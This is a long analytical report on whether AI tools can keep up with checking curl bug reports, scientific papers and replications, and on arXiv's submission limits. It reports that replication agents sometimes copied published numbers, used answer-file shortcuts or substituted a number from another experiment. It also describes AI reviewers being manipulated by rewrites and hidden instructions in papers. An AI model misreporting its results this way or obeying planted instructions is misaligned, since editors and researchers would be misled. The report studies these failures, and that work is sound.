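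The load kept growing. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. For a stretch in October, about ten new reports arrived each day.

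Since 26 October the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this spreads the work in each report without reducing it, and gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users have the fix. The team would have liked to dismiss minor flaws altogether, but if curl refuses to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue CVE, the person who found it can appeal and somebody else will register it.

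### What newer AI tools found

AI tools have found many real errors in curl. @IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, reports that three such tools led to 200–300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. In June 2026 curl's developers fixed 18 vulnerabilities at once, six of which had been found by the tool AISLE, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*. One of the six had been in the code since March 2001, more than twice as long as Kempe's mistake lasted.

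The tools are much worse at judging how serious a bug is. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl's code, it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted one. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service sent the team 45 at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 |
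| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report was backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 91% if any bug counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Stenberg notes that the team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, so the second figure is lower than it would have been a year earlier.

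At least one recent find was serious. In October 2026 curl fixed a flaw that let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, as Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* reports. A team that had started ignoring AI-assisted reports might have missed a flaw like this. The flaw was already in the code during the July break, so the absence of trouble that month doesn't show that pausing was safe.

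### Good reports can strain a team too

A correct report can take more work than a false one, because once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, it has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, and publish an advisory. Suppose a confirmed report takes 16 hours and any other report takes four. The team would then have spent about 67 hours a month on reports in 2025 and about 180 in April 2026. The work would have grown by a factor of more than two and a half, while the number of reports doubled.

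Recruiting help is also hard. Work on serious flaws has to stay private and needs unusual skills, and Stenberg would need more paying customers to hire people with those skills. *Organization Science* could double its number of senior editors, but a project like curl has no comparable supply of experts.

Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a software security company. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them at 30 minutes each would have cost $128,000, not including any fixes. Contrast Security sells an alternative to such scans, so it has reason to pick a dramatic case, but the arithmetic is right for anyone who needs a person to review every finding.

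Still, a flood of good reports is better than a flood of false ones, because each good report makes the software a little safer. The flood may also end, because fixing old bugs leaves fewer to find. Stenberg expects it to slow eventually, though he also points out that curl's options can be combined in an almost infinite number of ways, and AI tools keep trying strange combinations that no real user would. Duplicates should be easier to deal with, since one fix resolves all of them.

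Curl's experience partly supports the optimists who expect AI checkers to keep pace. AI tools have found flaws in its code that people missed for decades. But a person still has to decide what each finding means, so better AI critics have so far increased the demand for human checking.

### What running the code can settle

Security teams have one great advantage over judges, because a good report now comes with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. A maintainer can run it and see whether curl crashes, so the prose no longer matters much. Reproducers used to be hard for reporters to write, but Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that AI can now write one with "a prompt or two". Curl's computers also run about 200 automatic checks on proposed code changes before any person needs to look at them.

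Even so, a reproducer can show that curl misbehaves but not whether an attacker could gain anything from it, and most of the 45 reports went wrong on that second point. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Daniel's week, October 24* that by October 2026 curl was limiting each contributor to two open proposals at a time, because AI-assisted changes had become so common and their quality was uneven.

In court, the nearest thing to a reproducer is looking up a citation. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this, which should make invented cases rarer. But AI also makes arguments that hurt the client in ways that are easy to miss. To find out whether a real precedent supports a claim, somebody has to read it and compare its facts with those of the current case, and two competent judges may still disagree. If AI starts misusing real cases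 instead of inventing them, courts will no longer be able to catch its errors by looking up citations.

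## How well AI tools find errors in papers

People can't confirm most errors in a scientific paper by running a program, the way curl's maintainers confirm bugs. The case for AI checkers therefore depends on their precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and their recall (the share of real errors that they find). Researchers have measured recall several times, but they know much less about precision because measuring it means checking every reported error by hand.

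### Errors found and missed

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5, an OpenAI model. One copy of the model looks for errors and a second tries to remove false alarms. They counted only objective errors, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in a proof and tables that contradict the text. To measure recall, they took five of their own papers, made three copies of each and planted six errors in every copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 errors on average, doing best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

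*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI tools on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. AI models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information that a careful reviewer would ask for. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Price was a poor guide to quality. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper, while the commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 and found 57 errors.

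The best system in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) had a similar result, finding 71.6% of the errors planted in 24 papers from eight fields. It reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. The model it uses found 59.8% when it read the whole paper at once. The system caught 85% of flaws in experiments but only 47% of small changes to formulas. Bianchi and colleagues' checker, however, did best on mathematics, so it is too early to say which kinds of error AI finds most easily.

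Planted errors may differ from the mistakes people make. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors in equations or proofs that had led to corrections or retractions. Google's tool splits a paper into parts, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and searches the web to remove invented claims from its report. It found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%), compared with 16 (55.2%) for a single request to the same model. In one paper, the model accepted a false claim when given a single request, while the tool refuted it with a counterexample.

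This is the most impressive result so far, but it is based on only 29 errors, so the tool's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%. The model may also have seen some of the retraction notices in training. A collection of known errors leaves out the ones nobody has noticed, which are the ones journals most need help with.

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) compared AI comments with human reviews of 20 computer architecture submissions. The best model raised 85% of the points that the human reviewers had raised, including points where its comment was only related to theirs. AI comments that matched no human comment may still be right.

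| Study | Errors to find | Recall | Precision | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted in 15 copies of AI papers | 60% | 83%, measured on 60 other papers | under $0.50 |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in 26 papers | 90% | not measured | — |
| Litvak | 100 planted in 10 psychology papers | 30–71% | not measured | $0.004 to about $50 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | planted in 24 papers from eight fields | 72% (best system) | not measured | — |
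| Wu | points raised by human reviewers of 20 papers | 85% (best model) | 63–69% | — |

### Whether published papers are getting worse

Bianchi and colleagues also ran their checker on 2,500 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 3.8 errors per paper from NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 per paper from NeurIPS 2025, a rise of 55%. For ICLR papers, the average rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025.

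Running the same checker on papers from different years is close to a fair test of whether accepted papers have got worse, and the result gives pessimists some support. NeurIPS changed its rules on appendices during this period, which gave the checker more to read, but the number of flags also rose when the researchers gave it only the first ten pages of each paper.

But these are counts of flags, not of confirmed errors. If newer papers use more unusual notation, for example, the checker may raise more false alarms on them. Most of the errors that people confirmed were minor. Even if papers have got worse, AI writing may not be the reason, since these conferences were growing quickly and authors may have been more rushed.

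### How many alarms are false

Bianchi and colleagues measured their checker's precision by examining all 316 flags it raised in 60 published papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The false alarms came mostly from unusual notation and from mistakes in converting the papers to text, such as a lost square root sign. The researchers were judging their own tool, and they chose only papers in which it had flagged at least one potentially serious error, so its precision on other papers may differ.

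People judged 86 of the confirmed errors to be serious, which is 27% of all flags, so an editor who cared only about serious errors would dismiss almost three flags in four. The checker can help sort them. It marked 76 of the confirmed errors as serious, and people agreed about 62 of those. One serious error invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results.

GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors in Litvak's ten papers, but it made 512 comments in all, which someone might need to sort. Many of the other comments may also be right, since the original papers probably had flaws of their own, but nobody has checked.

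Authors seem willing to tolerate some false alarms. In a public trial of the system that Nguyen and colleagues tested, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and 109 of the disliked comments were probably false alarms. Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted to two conferences, ICML and STOC. In a survey, 65% of ICML respondents and 56% of STOC respondents called its comments mostly or entirely factual. More than a third of the ICML respondents said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix. But only 857 authors answered, while the conferences had more than 4,700 submissions, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply. Authors also know their own papers, so they can dismiss a wrong comment much faster than an editor can.

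Even a very low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a tool has enough references to check. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an AI-assisted search for invented references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The search found them in one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. The papers contained about 125 million references, so a program that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would have produced 12,500 false alarms. Topaz's team added several layers of checks, including human ones, and reached an accuracy of 91%.

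*Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the papers the team flagged, none of them because of the invented references.

### Sorting the alarms from 1,000 papers

Suppose an AI checker flags 70% of seriously flawed papers and 10% of sound ones, and a specialist needs two hours to check each flag. The table compares two sets of 1,000 papers, one with 50 seriously flawed papers and the other with 300.

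| | 50 flawed papers | 300 flawed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 35 | 210 |
| Sound papers flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 27% | 75% |
| Hours needed to sort the alarms | 260 | 560 |
| Hours per flawed paper found | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Flawed papers missed | 15 | 90 |
| Share of unflagged papers that are flawed | 1.7% | 12.5% |

Either way, sorting the alarms takes far less time than having specialists spend ten hours on every paper, which would take 10,000 hours. The checker also becomes more useful as papers get worse, because a larger share of its alarms are right.

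When 50 papers are flawed, an editor can be fairly confident in a paper the AI checker doesn't flag, but when 300 are flawed, one unflagged paper in eight has a serious error, even though the checker is just as accurate. Giving all 720 unflagged papers a full ten-hour review would take 7,200 hours, which would use up most of the time the checker saves. AI checkers can therefore keep up with the number of papers and still let more flawed ones through.

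The 10% false-alarm rate may well be too low. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged at least one error in 99.2% of published papers, so an editor who followed up every flag would have to look at almost every paper. It flagged a potentially serious error in 24% of ICLR papers and 31% of NeurIPS papers, though some of those alarms were correct. If 30% of sound papers raised an alarm, the editor with 50 flawed papers would have 320 alarms to check, which would take 640 hours. Only 11% of those alarms would be correct.

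### Whether different models miss the same errors

A journal could catch more errors by running several checkers on every paper, but the gain is much smaller than it would be if the checkers missed errors independently. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, six models each found between 33% and 71.6% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, all six would have missed less than 1% of the errors, but they all missed 16.7%. With independent misses, Litvak's eleven systems would almost certainly have found all 100 errors between them, but they found 93.

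Some errors are harder to find than others, for people as well as machines, so this doesn't prove that the models share blind spots because of how companies train them. All seven errors that Litvak's systems missed were omissions, which leave no wrong words to flag. In one paper, he had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether they left out inconvenient results.

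Different models together caught more errors than the best one alone, but extra copies of the same model may add nothing. When Litvak ran models from the major AI companies three times on the same papers, the repeats found no additional errors. This weakens the optimists' argument that journals can keep up by running more copies of a checker.

Pooling AI reviews also produces more comments to check. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, though many must be duplicates. In Wu's study, going from four AI reviewers to ten raised recall from 72% to 85%, but it also raised the number of comments that matched no human comment from 9 to 29 per paper. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model lists ten possible problems each time and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, so someone may have to read about 100 to find it.

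Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers share judgements. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. AI reviews of the same paper also resembled each other more than human reviews did. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier work by several groups, including Goel and others (2025), on how similar language models' outputs are.

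Agreement among the AI reviewers would be welcome if they were usually right. But when a paper that ICLR accepted was compared with one it rejected, the accepted paper had the higher average score 82% of the time with human scores and 71% of the time with AI scores. This comparison favours people, because ICLR used the human scores to make its decisions. Similar scores and wording also don't show that the reviewers missed the same errors. The results from pooled checkers are better evidence on whether they did.

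People and AI seem to notice different things. Nguyen and colleagues found that human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper's novelty or overall approach, while AI comments concentrated on technical details. Adding a person to an AI checker may therefore help more than adding a second AI.

### Fooling an AI reviewer

In the July 2026 Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, Ananya reported on the problems of using AI in peer review. Baumann and colleagues tested one weakness by having a language model rewrite 60 ICLR submissions, with no new experiments and nobody checking the result. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

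Most of the changes were to style, and the more substantial ones mostly added interpretations that the results didn't support. Scores rose with all three reviewing models and both rewriting models, so the weakness isn't limited to one company's system. AI reviewers apparently still reward polished prose, which human editors may be learning to distrust, as Kusumegi and colleagues' findings suggest they should.

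Part of the increase may be deserved, since a rewritten paper may be clearer, but greater clarity can hardly justify higher marks for unsupported claims. The increase is also fairly small and would matter mainly for papers close to the acceptance threshold.

More importantly, the experiment measured overall scores, not whether the reviewers found specific errors. Writing style may have much less effect on a checker that looks only for wrong formulas or invalid steps. Other researchers have manipulated AI reviewers by hiding instructions in a paper and by making small changes to its wording. Most conferences reject papers in which they find hidden instructions, but many allow authors to improve their writing with AI.

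A trick that fools one human reviewer often fails on the next, but Baumann and colleagues point out that if many journals use the same AI model, one trick can work at all of them. They want organisers to test AI reviewers against deliberate manipulation before letting them influence decisions.

### Why planted errors may be the easy case

An error planted in a finished paper often contradicts the rest of it. If a researcher changes a sample size in the text, for example, the old number may still be in a table. An author who makes the same mistake while writing would probably repeat it throughout the paper. Nguyen and colleagues add that a language model invented their planted errors, so language models may notice them easily.

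The good results of Google's tool on real errors suggest that AI can find consistent mistakes. But as far as anyone knows, those papers weren't written to get past an AI checker. An author with access to the checker could write several versions of a flawed argument and submit one that passes. If the checker catches 70% of flawed arguments and each version has an independent chance of passing, at least one of five versions will pass 83% of the time. If it catches 90%, this falls to 41%, which is still far too high.

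Honest authors can cause a milder form of the same problem. If they run a checker before submitting and correct everything it finds, only the errors it missed remain. A journal that then uses the same checker will find very little, however many errors are left. The authors have still improved their papers, but the journal needs a different checker or a person to find the rest.

AI debate training also favours any argument that gets past the judge, even a flawed one. Litvak's and Bianchi's benchmarks can't show how well a checker would catch errors favoured in this way, because none of their errors were chosen for getting past the checker.

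A fair test would compare three kinds of serious error in the same field: errors planted in finished papers, authors' unintentional mistakes, and errors in papers that skilled authors had revised against a checker until it flagged nothing. Specialists would confirm that the errors were equally serious. The organisers would run both that checker and a second one the authors had never seen. Sound papers would need to go through the same revisions, so that the test could measure false alarms as well as the share of errors caught.

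With about 93 papers of each kind, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 70% to 50%. If the second checker caught the revised errors about as often as the planted ones, journals could protect themselves by keeping one checker private and changing it regularly. If it missed most of them too, high scores on planted errors would be weak evidence of how well AI checkers handle arguments written to get past them.

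## Whether AI can speed up replication

An AI checker may detect inconsistent numbers by reading a paper. Checking whether the numbers are right usually requires repeating at least part of the research. AI can now do much of the computer work for this, often without help, but in many fields collecting data takes most of the time.

### Three ways to repeat a study

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of repetition. Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data. A robustness test applies other reasonable analyses to the same data. Replication means studying the same question with new data. People often call all three "replication", so a claim that AI has made replication easy may refer only to rerunning code.

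Suppose a study of 200 pupils finds that a reading course raises test scores. A reproduction could reveal that a programming mistake left out 20 of the pupils. A robustness test could show that the benefit disappears once the analysis allows for the pupils' ages. A replication with other pupils could show that the original result was a fluke, or cast doubt on invented data. A reproduction would normally miss invented data, because rerunning the analysis on them gives the same answer. If the test measured reading badly, all three could confirm a wrong conclusion.

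Reproduction is still worth doing. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) argues that failed reproductions are more common than fabrication and easier to deal with, since they come from incomplete descriptions and fragile code.

### How human teams did in SCORE

The best recent baseline for human checking comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. It began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers, who tested claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Its main results came out in April 2026.

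| | Reproduction | Robustness test | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers tested | 143 | 100 | 164 |
| Researchers credited as authors | 128 | 491 | 292 |
| Result | 74% reproduced at least approximately, 54% precisely | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion | 49% replicated |

That is about one researcher per reproduction, two per replication and five per robustness test, where at least five analysts worked on each paper. It is only a rough measure of effort, because it doesn't count the hours each person worked or the participants in the new experiments.

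Missing data prevented most reproductions, since only 24% of 600 papers had data available. Researchers at least approximately reproduced 91% of papers when the original team had shared both data and code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) are trying to automate reproduction in an intermediate case, where AI has the data and a description of the methods but no code.

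Replications were harder to arrange. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that teams started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Which papers they attempted depended largely on time, cost and expertise. The New York Times (2026) describes how team members recruited volunteers to take the original tests, or obtained their own data for studies based on government statistics.

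The 49% success rate depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original claim wrong. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A researcher needs about 120 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but about 780 for one of 0.10. The median replication had a sample of 545, which gives roughly a 65% chance of detecting the smaller effect, so some of the failed replications may have missed real effects.

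The papers SCORE tested were 7 to 17 years old by the time it published its results. Earlier projects were slow too. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites one in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers and another that took over five years to replicate 100 psychology studies.

### Human teams and AI-led teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social science results. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and the AI-led teams had to let an AI do the work with as little guidance as possible.

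The AI-led approach succeeded 37% of the time. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the success rate of human-only teams was 57 percentage points higher, which suggests a rate of about 94%. AI-assisted teams did about as well as human-only teams.

Human-only teams also found the most major errors. AI-assisted teams found fewer, but 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. According to the earlier version, AI-led teams trailed the others by 25 points at proposing thorough robustness checks and by 33 points at carrying them out.

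Brodeur and colleagues released their first results in January 2025, so the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. They call the 37% a lower bound on what AI can do.

The closest thing to a 2026 repeat is a small experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 machine-learning and social science papers. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with an agent (an AI system that writes and runs code on its own) based on GPT-5.4. Sessions by hand took 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. Five sessions by hand hit the three-hour limit, but none of the agent sessions did.

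In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the person only had to start the agent. This probably matters more than the doubling in speed, because one person could start many such sessions at once and step in only when an agent gets stuck. But Nadgir and colleagues measured how quickly people finished and had no independently verified answers to check the results against, so their experiment doesn't overturn the earlier finding that people working without AI noticed more major errors.

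### How well agents reproduce papers now

CORE-Bench is a set of tasks in which an agent gets a paper's code and data, has to make the code run, and then answers questions about the results. In 2024 the best agent solved 19% of the tasks in the hardest version. In Nadgir and colleagues' corrected version, the best agent solved all 39 tasks and the next four each solved 38.

The benchmark needed correcting because capable agents had exposed its flaws. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as reading an answer from an existing file without running anything. Agents still scored high after these problems were fixed, and they also scored high on 19 tasks from fields including physics and engineering.

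Social science papers with less tidy code are harder to reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and OpenAI's Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Codex often stopped when a software package was missing or the code referred to a folder on the author's computer.

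An agent may do better on a task if it recognises the paper. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed titles and authors' names from CORE-Bench's social science tasks, Claude Code's score fell from 100% to 88.9% and Codex's from 100% to 76.5%.

These scores mostly measure whether an agent can get working code to run. As *ReplicatorBench* (2026) points out, existing benchmarks rely on papers already known to reproduce, so they can't measure how well an agent recognises one that fails to reproduce. A journal would need to know that before trusting an agent's approval.

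### Whether to trust an agent's verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible when they had only the replication files. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents sometimes copied the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it.

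The researchers then told the agents to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. Accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. So seeing the paper was enough to lower Claude Code's accuracy, while Codex did much worse once it was told to look for agreement. Ten tasks are too few to measure either effect precisely.

A journal could prevent much of this by having the agent run the code before it sees the published results. This would reduce accuracy very little, since access to the paper raised Claude Code's overall accuracy only from 93.4% to 94.5%.

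Editors can't rely on an agent's own confidence to decide which results a person should check. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly and found that they were right 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%. No agent was better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In one failed run, an agent found an empty data folder, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

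Even a correct match can mislead. The Russian article *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents reproduce 14 astronomy papers. For 11 of the 13 papers from *Nature*, the agents couldn't establish exactly which steps to follow. For the one paper not from *Nature*, the researchers ran 12 versions of the analysis, which gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one version matched the published value of about 2.70, and it needed a small correction that was in the paper but that the agents hadn't realised mattered.

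The researchers had fixed all 12 versions in advance. An agent that instead tries one analysis after another and stops at the first match could easily succeed by luck. If each of 12 independent analyses had a 10% chance of landing near the published number, at least one would do so 72% of the time.

### Checking papers in bulk

AI agents have already begun checking papers in bulk. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, SAI Labs used them to examine 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026 and rerun experiments where possible. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, only eight had more than 80% of their claims reproduced. The other 84 aren't necessarily wrong, because an agent may fail to reproduce a claim if the authors didn't share something it needed or if it made a mistake. Somebody has to examine each failure to find the cause.

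A dispute in economics shows what can happen when nobody does this first. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who study inequality. The audit listed 147 serious problems, 94 of which were contestable choices rather than defects, and concluded that none overturned a paper's core result. It appeared six days before a California vote on a billionaire tax. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job".

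Pielke concludes that independent checking now takes far less effort. That is probably right for reproductions and robustness tests, but accusations also take less effort to make. The auditor published neither code nor data, so anyone verifying the 147 problems had to start from the papers. Journals could reasonably require people who report a failed reproduction to supply the code that shows it, as curl's maintainers expect of bug reporters.

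### What stays on the old timetable

AI can speed up the planning and analysis of a replication but not the growth of a cell culture or the course of a disease. Suppose a study needs three months of planning, 18 months of data collection and three months of analysis. If AI makes the planning and analysis ten times faster, the total falls from 24 months to 18.6. Even if planning and analysis took no time, the study would still take 18 months.

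Faster software speeds up only part of replication. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a genetics program that agents helped rewrite. The new version finished a job in 15 minutes that used to take more than 15 hours. But people still had to collect the samples, and across the eight projects in the report, agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct.

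Some replications need no new measurements. In SCORE, 66 of the 164 replications used existing data that the original researchers hadn't used, and these succeeded about as often as the others. AI could greatly speed up this kind of work in economics and sociology, where public statistics are plentiful, and in astronomy, where researchers can search archives of old observations. Simulations and most machine-learning experiments can also run again at machine speed, although training a very large model again may cost too much.

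AI can sometimes expose a bad measurement without anyone repeating it. Qazinform reports that Sebastian Pios, a chemist in Hangzhou, noticed that an AI model's predictions of boiling points kept differing from the values in a standard reference database. He checked the original literature and found that the database was wrong. This works only where the model has learned a reliable pattern from other measurements.

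Laboratories could also save time by choosing to repeat the studies most likely to fail. In SCORE, two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time about whether findings would replicate, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective. If half of 100 findings are wrong and a laboratory can repeat only 50, choosing at random would expose about 25 of the wrong ones, and choosing with 77% accuracy would expose about 38. A successful reproduction is a weak guide to whether a finding will replicate, since SCORE found that its different measures of credibility were only weakly related. Newer AI models may predict better than the ones in SCORE, but the replications would take just as long.

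Replication therefore remains almost as slow as before in clinical trials, field ecology, most experimental psychology and much of laboratory biology. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years to repeat, and an ecologist who studies nesting birds usually gets one season a year. The delay also affects the training of AI debaters on these subjects, because a trainer could wait a few hours for an agent to rerun an analysis before rewarding a debater, but could hardly wait five years for a new trial.

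## Whether submission caps, fees and reviewing duties have worked

Most submission caps, fees and reviewing duties are too new to have much of a record. The best-documented case is arXiv, the preprint server, whose staff tried several milder measures before capping submissions in October 2026. Two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, have also explained their new rules in some detail.

### How arXiv came to limit submissions

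arXiv's moderators are volunteers who look at each submission before it goes online. They don't review it as a journal would, but they check that it is original research, of interest to other scholars and in the right category. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions for September of 2016, 2024 and 2026, and RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives the figure for 2025:

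| September | Submissions | Average growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | — |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2025 | 26,646 | 30% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 51% |

Submissions grew more slowly over the first nine months of 2026 than the last row suggests. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports 270,685 submissions from January to September, 30% more than in the same months of 2025.

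Growth also differs widely between subjects. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years. In theoretical particle physics, Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, found only 5% more papers in December 2025 than a year earlier. He had first reported a 53% rise because he searched by the date of the latest revision, so a paper posted in June and revised in December counted as a December paper.

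arXiv has about 300 moderators, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, so September's submissions came to about 135 each. Some take only seconds to reject. Xataka repeats an example from Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who helped run the site, of a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some of them empty. But somebody still has to look at it, and September's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

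Other papers are harder to deal with because they aren't obviously bad. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv is receiving a growing number of narrow papers, studies split into several articles, and dense texts written by AI. A paper can be correct and still be of little use. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that human understanding matters as well as correctness, and that AI is sometimes very bad at explaining things.

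### Endorsements and one-year bans

In autumn 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. According to 404 Media, arXiv staff said AI had made papers without new results especially fast and easy to write.

In January 2026 arXiv tightened its endorsement rule. New authors had previously needed only an academic email address, but now an established arXiv author has to vouch for them. This makes it harder to open accounts under false names, but also harder for genuine researchers who don't know anyone in the field to submit papers. It doesn't limit prolific authors who already have an account.

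In May arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI text. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as an invented reference or a note from the chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator flags the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. After the ban, arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from the author, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

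A ban deters authors much more than rejecting one paper does, and the high standard of proof protects people who only write like a chatbot. But like Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule, the ban misses authors who tidy up their text, and they can keep submitting thin papers every week. Research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted arXiv could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson says detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI changes and authors react to arXiv's measures.

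Submissions reached their September record after all three changes. They might have grown faster otherwise, but the changes didn't bring them back to a number the moderators could handle.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two new papers per calendar month. Since 2024, it has also limited each person to three submissions waiting at once. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how quickly anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who far exceeded it. She calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

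Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gave Gault a more specific reason. He said a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time. Good papers by other people can then wait days or weeks.

According to The Insider (2026), arXiv counts rejected papers towards the submission quota because moderators have spent time on them. Papers that the author deletes before publication don't count, and a paper still waiting from last month doesn't reduce this month's allowance. If authors can delete a paper after a moderator has started to question it, they could get their slot back by withdrawing it before it is rejected.

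A bigger gap is that each paper counts only against the uploader's limit. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. Five colleagues can post ten joint papers a month this way, while a lone author can post two. Shah's proposal, in which every co-author pays part of the charge, would prevent this, but arXiv would have to reliably identify every author of every paper.

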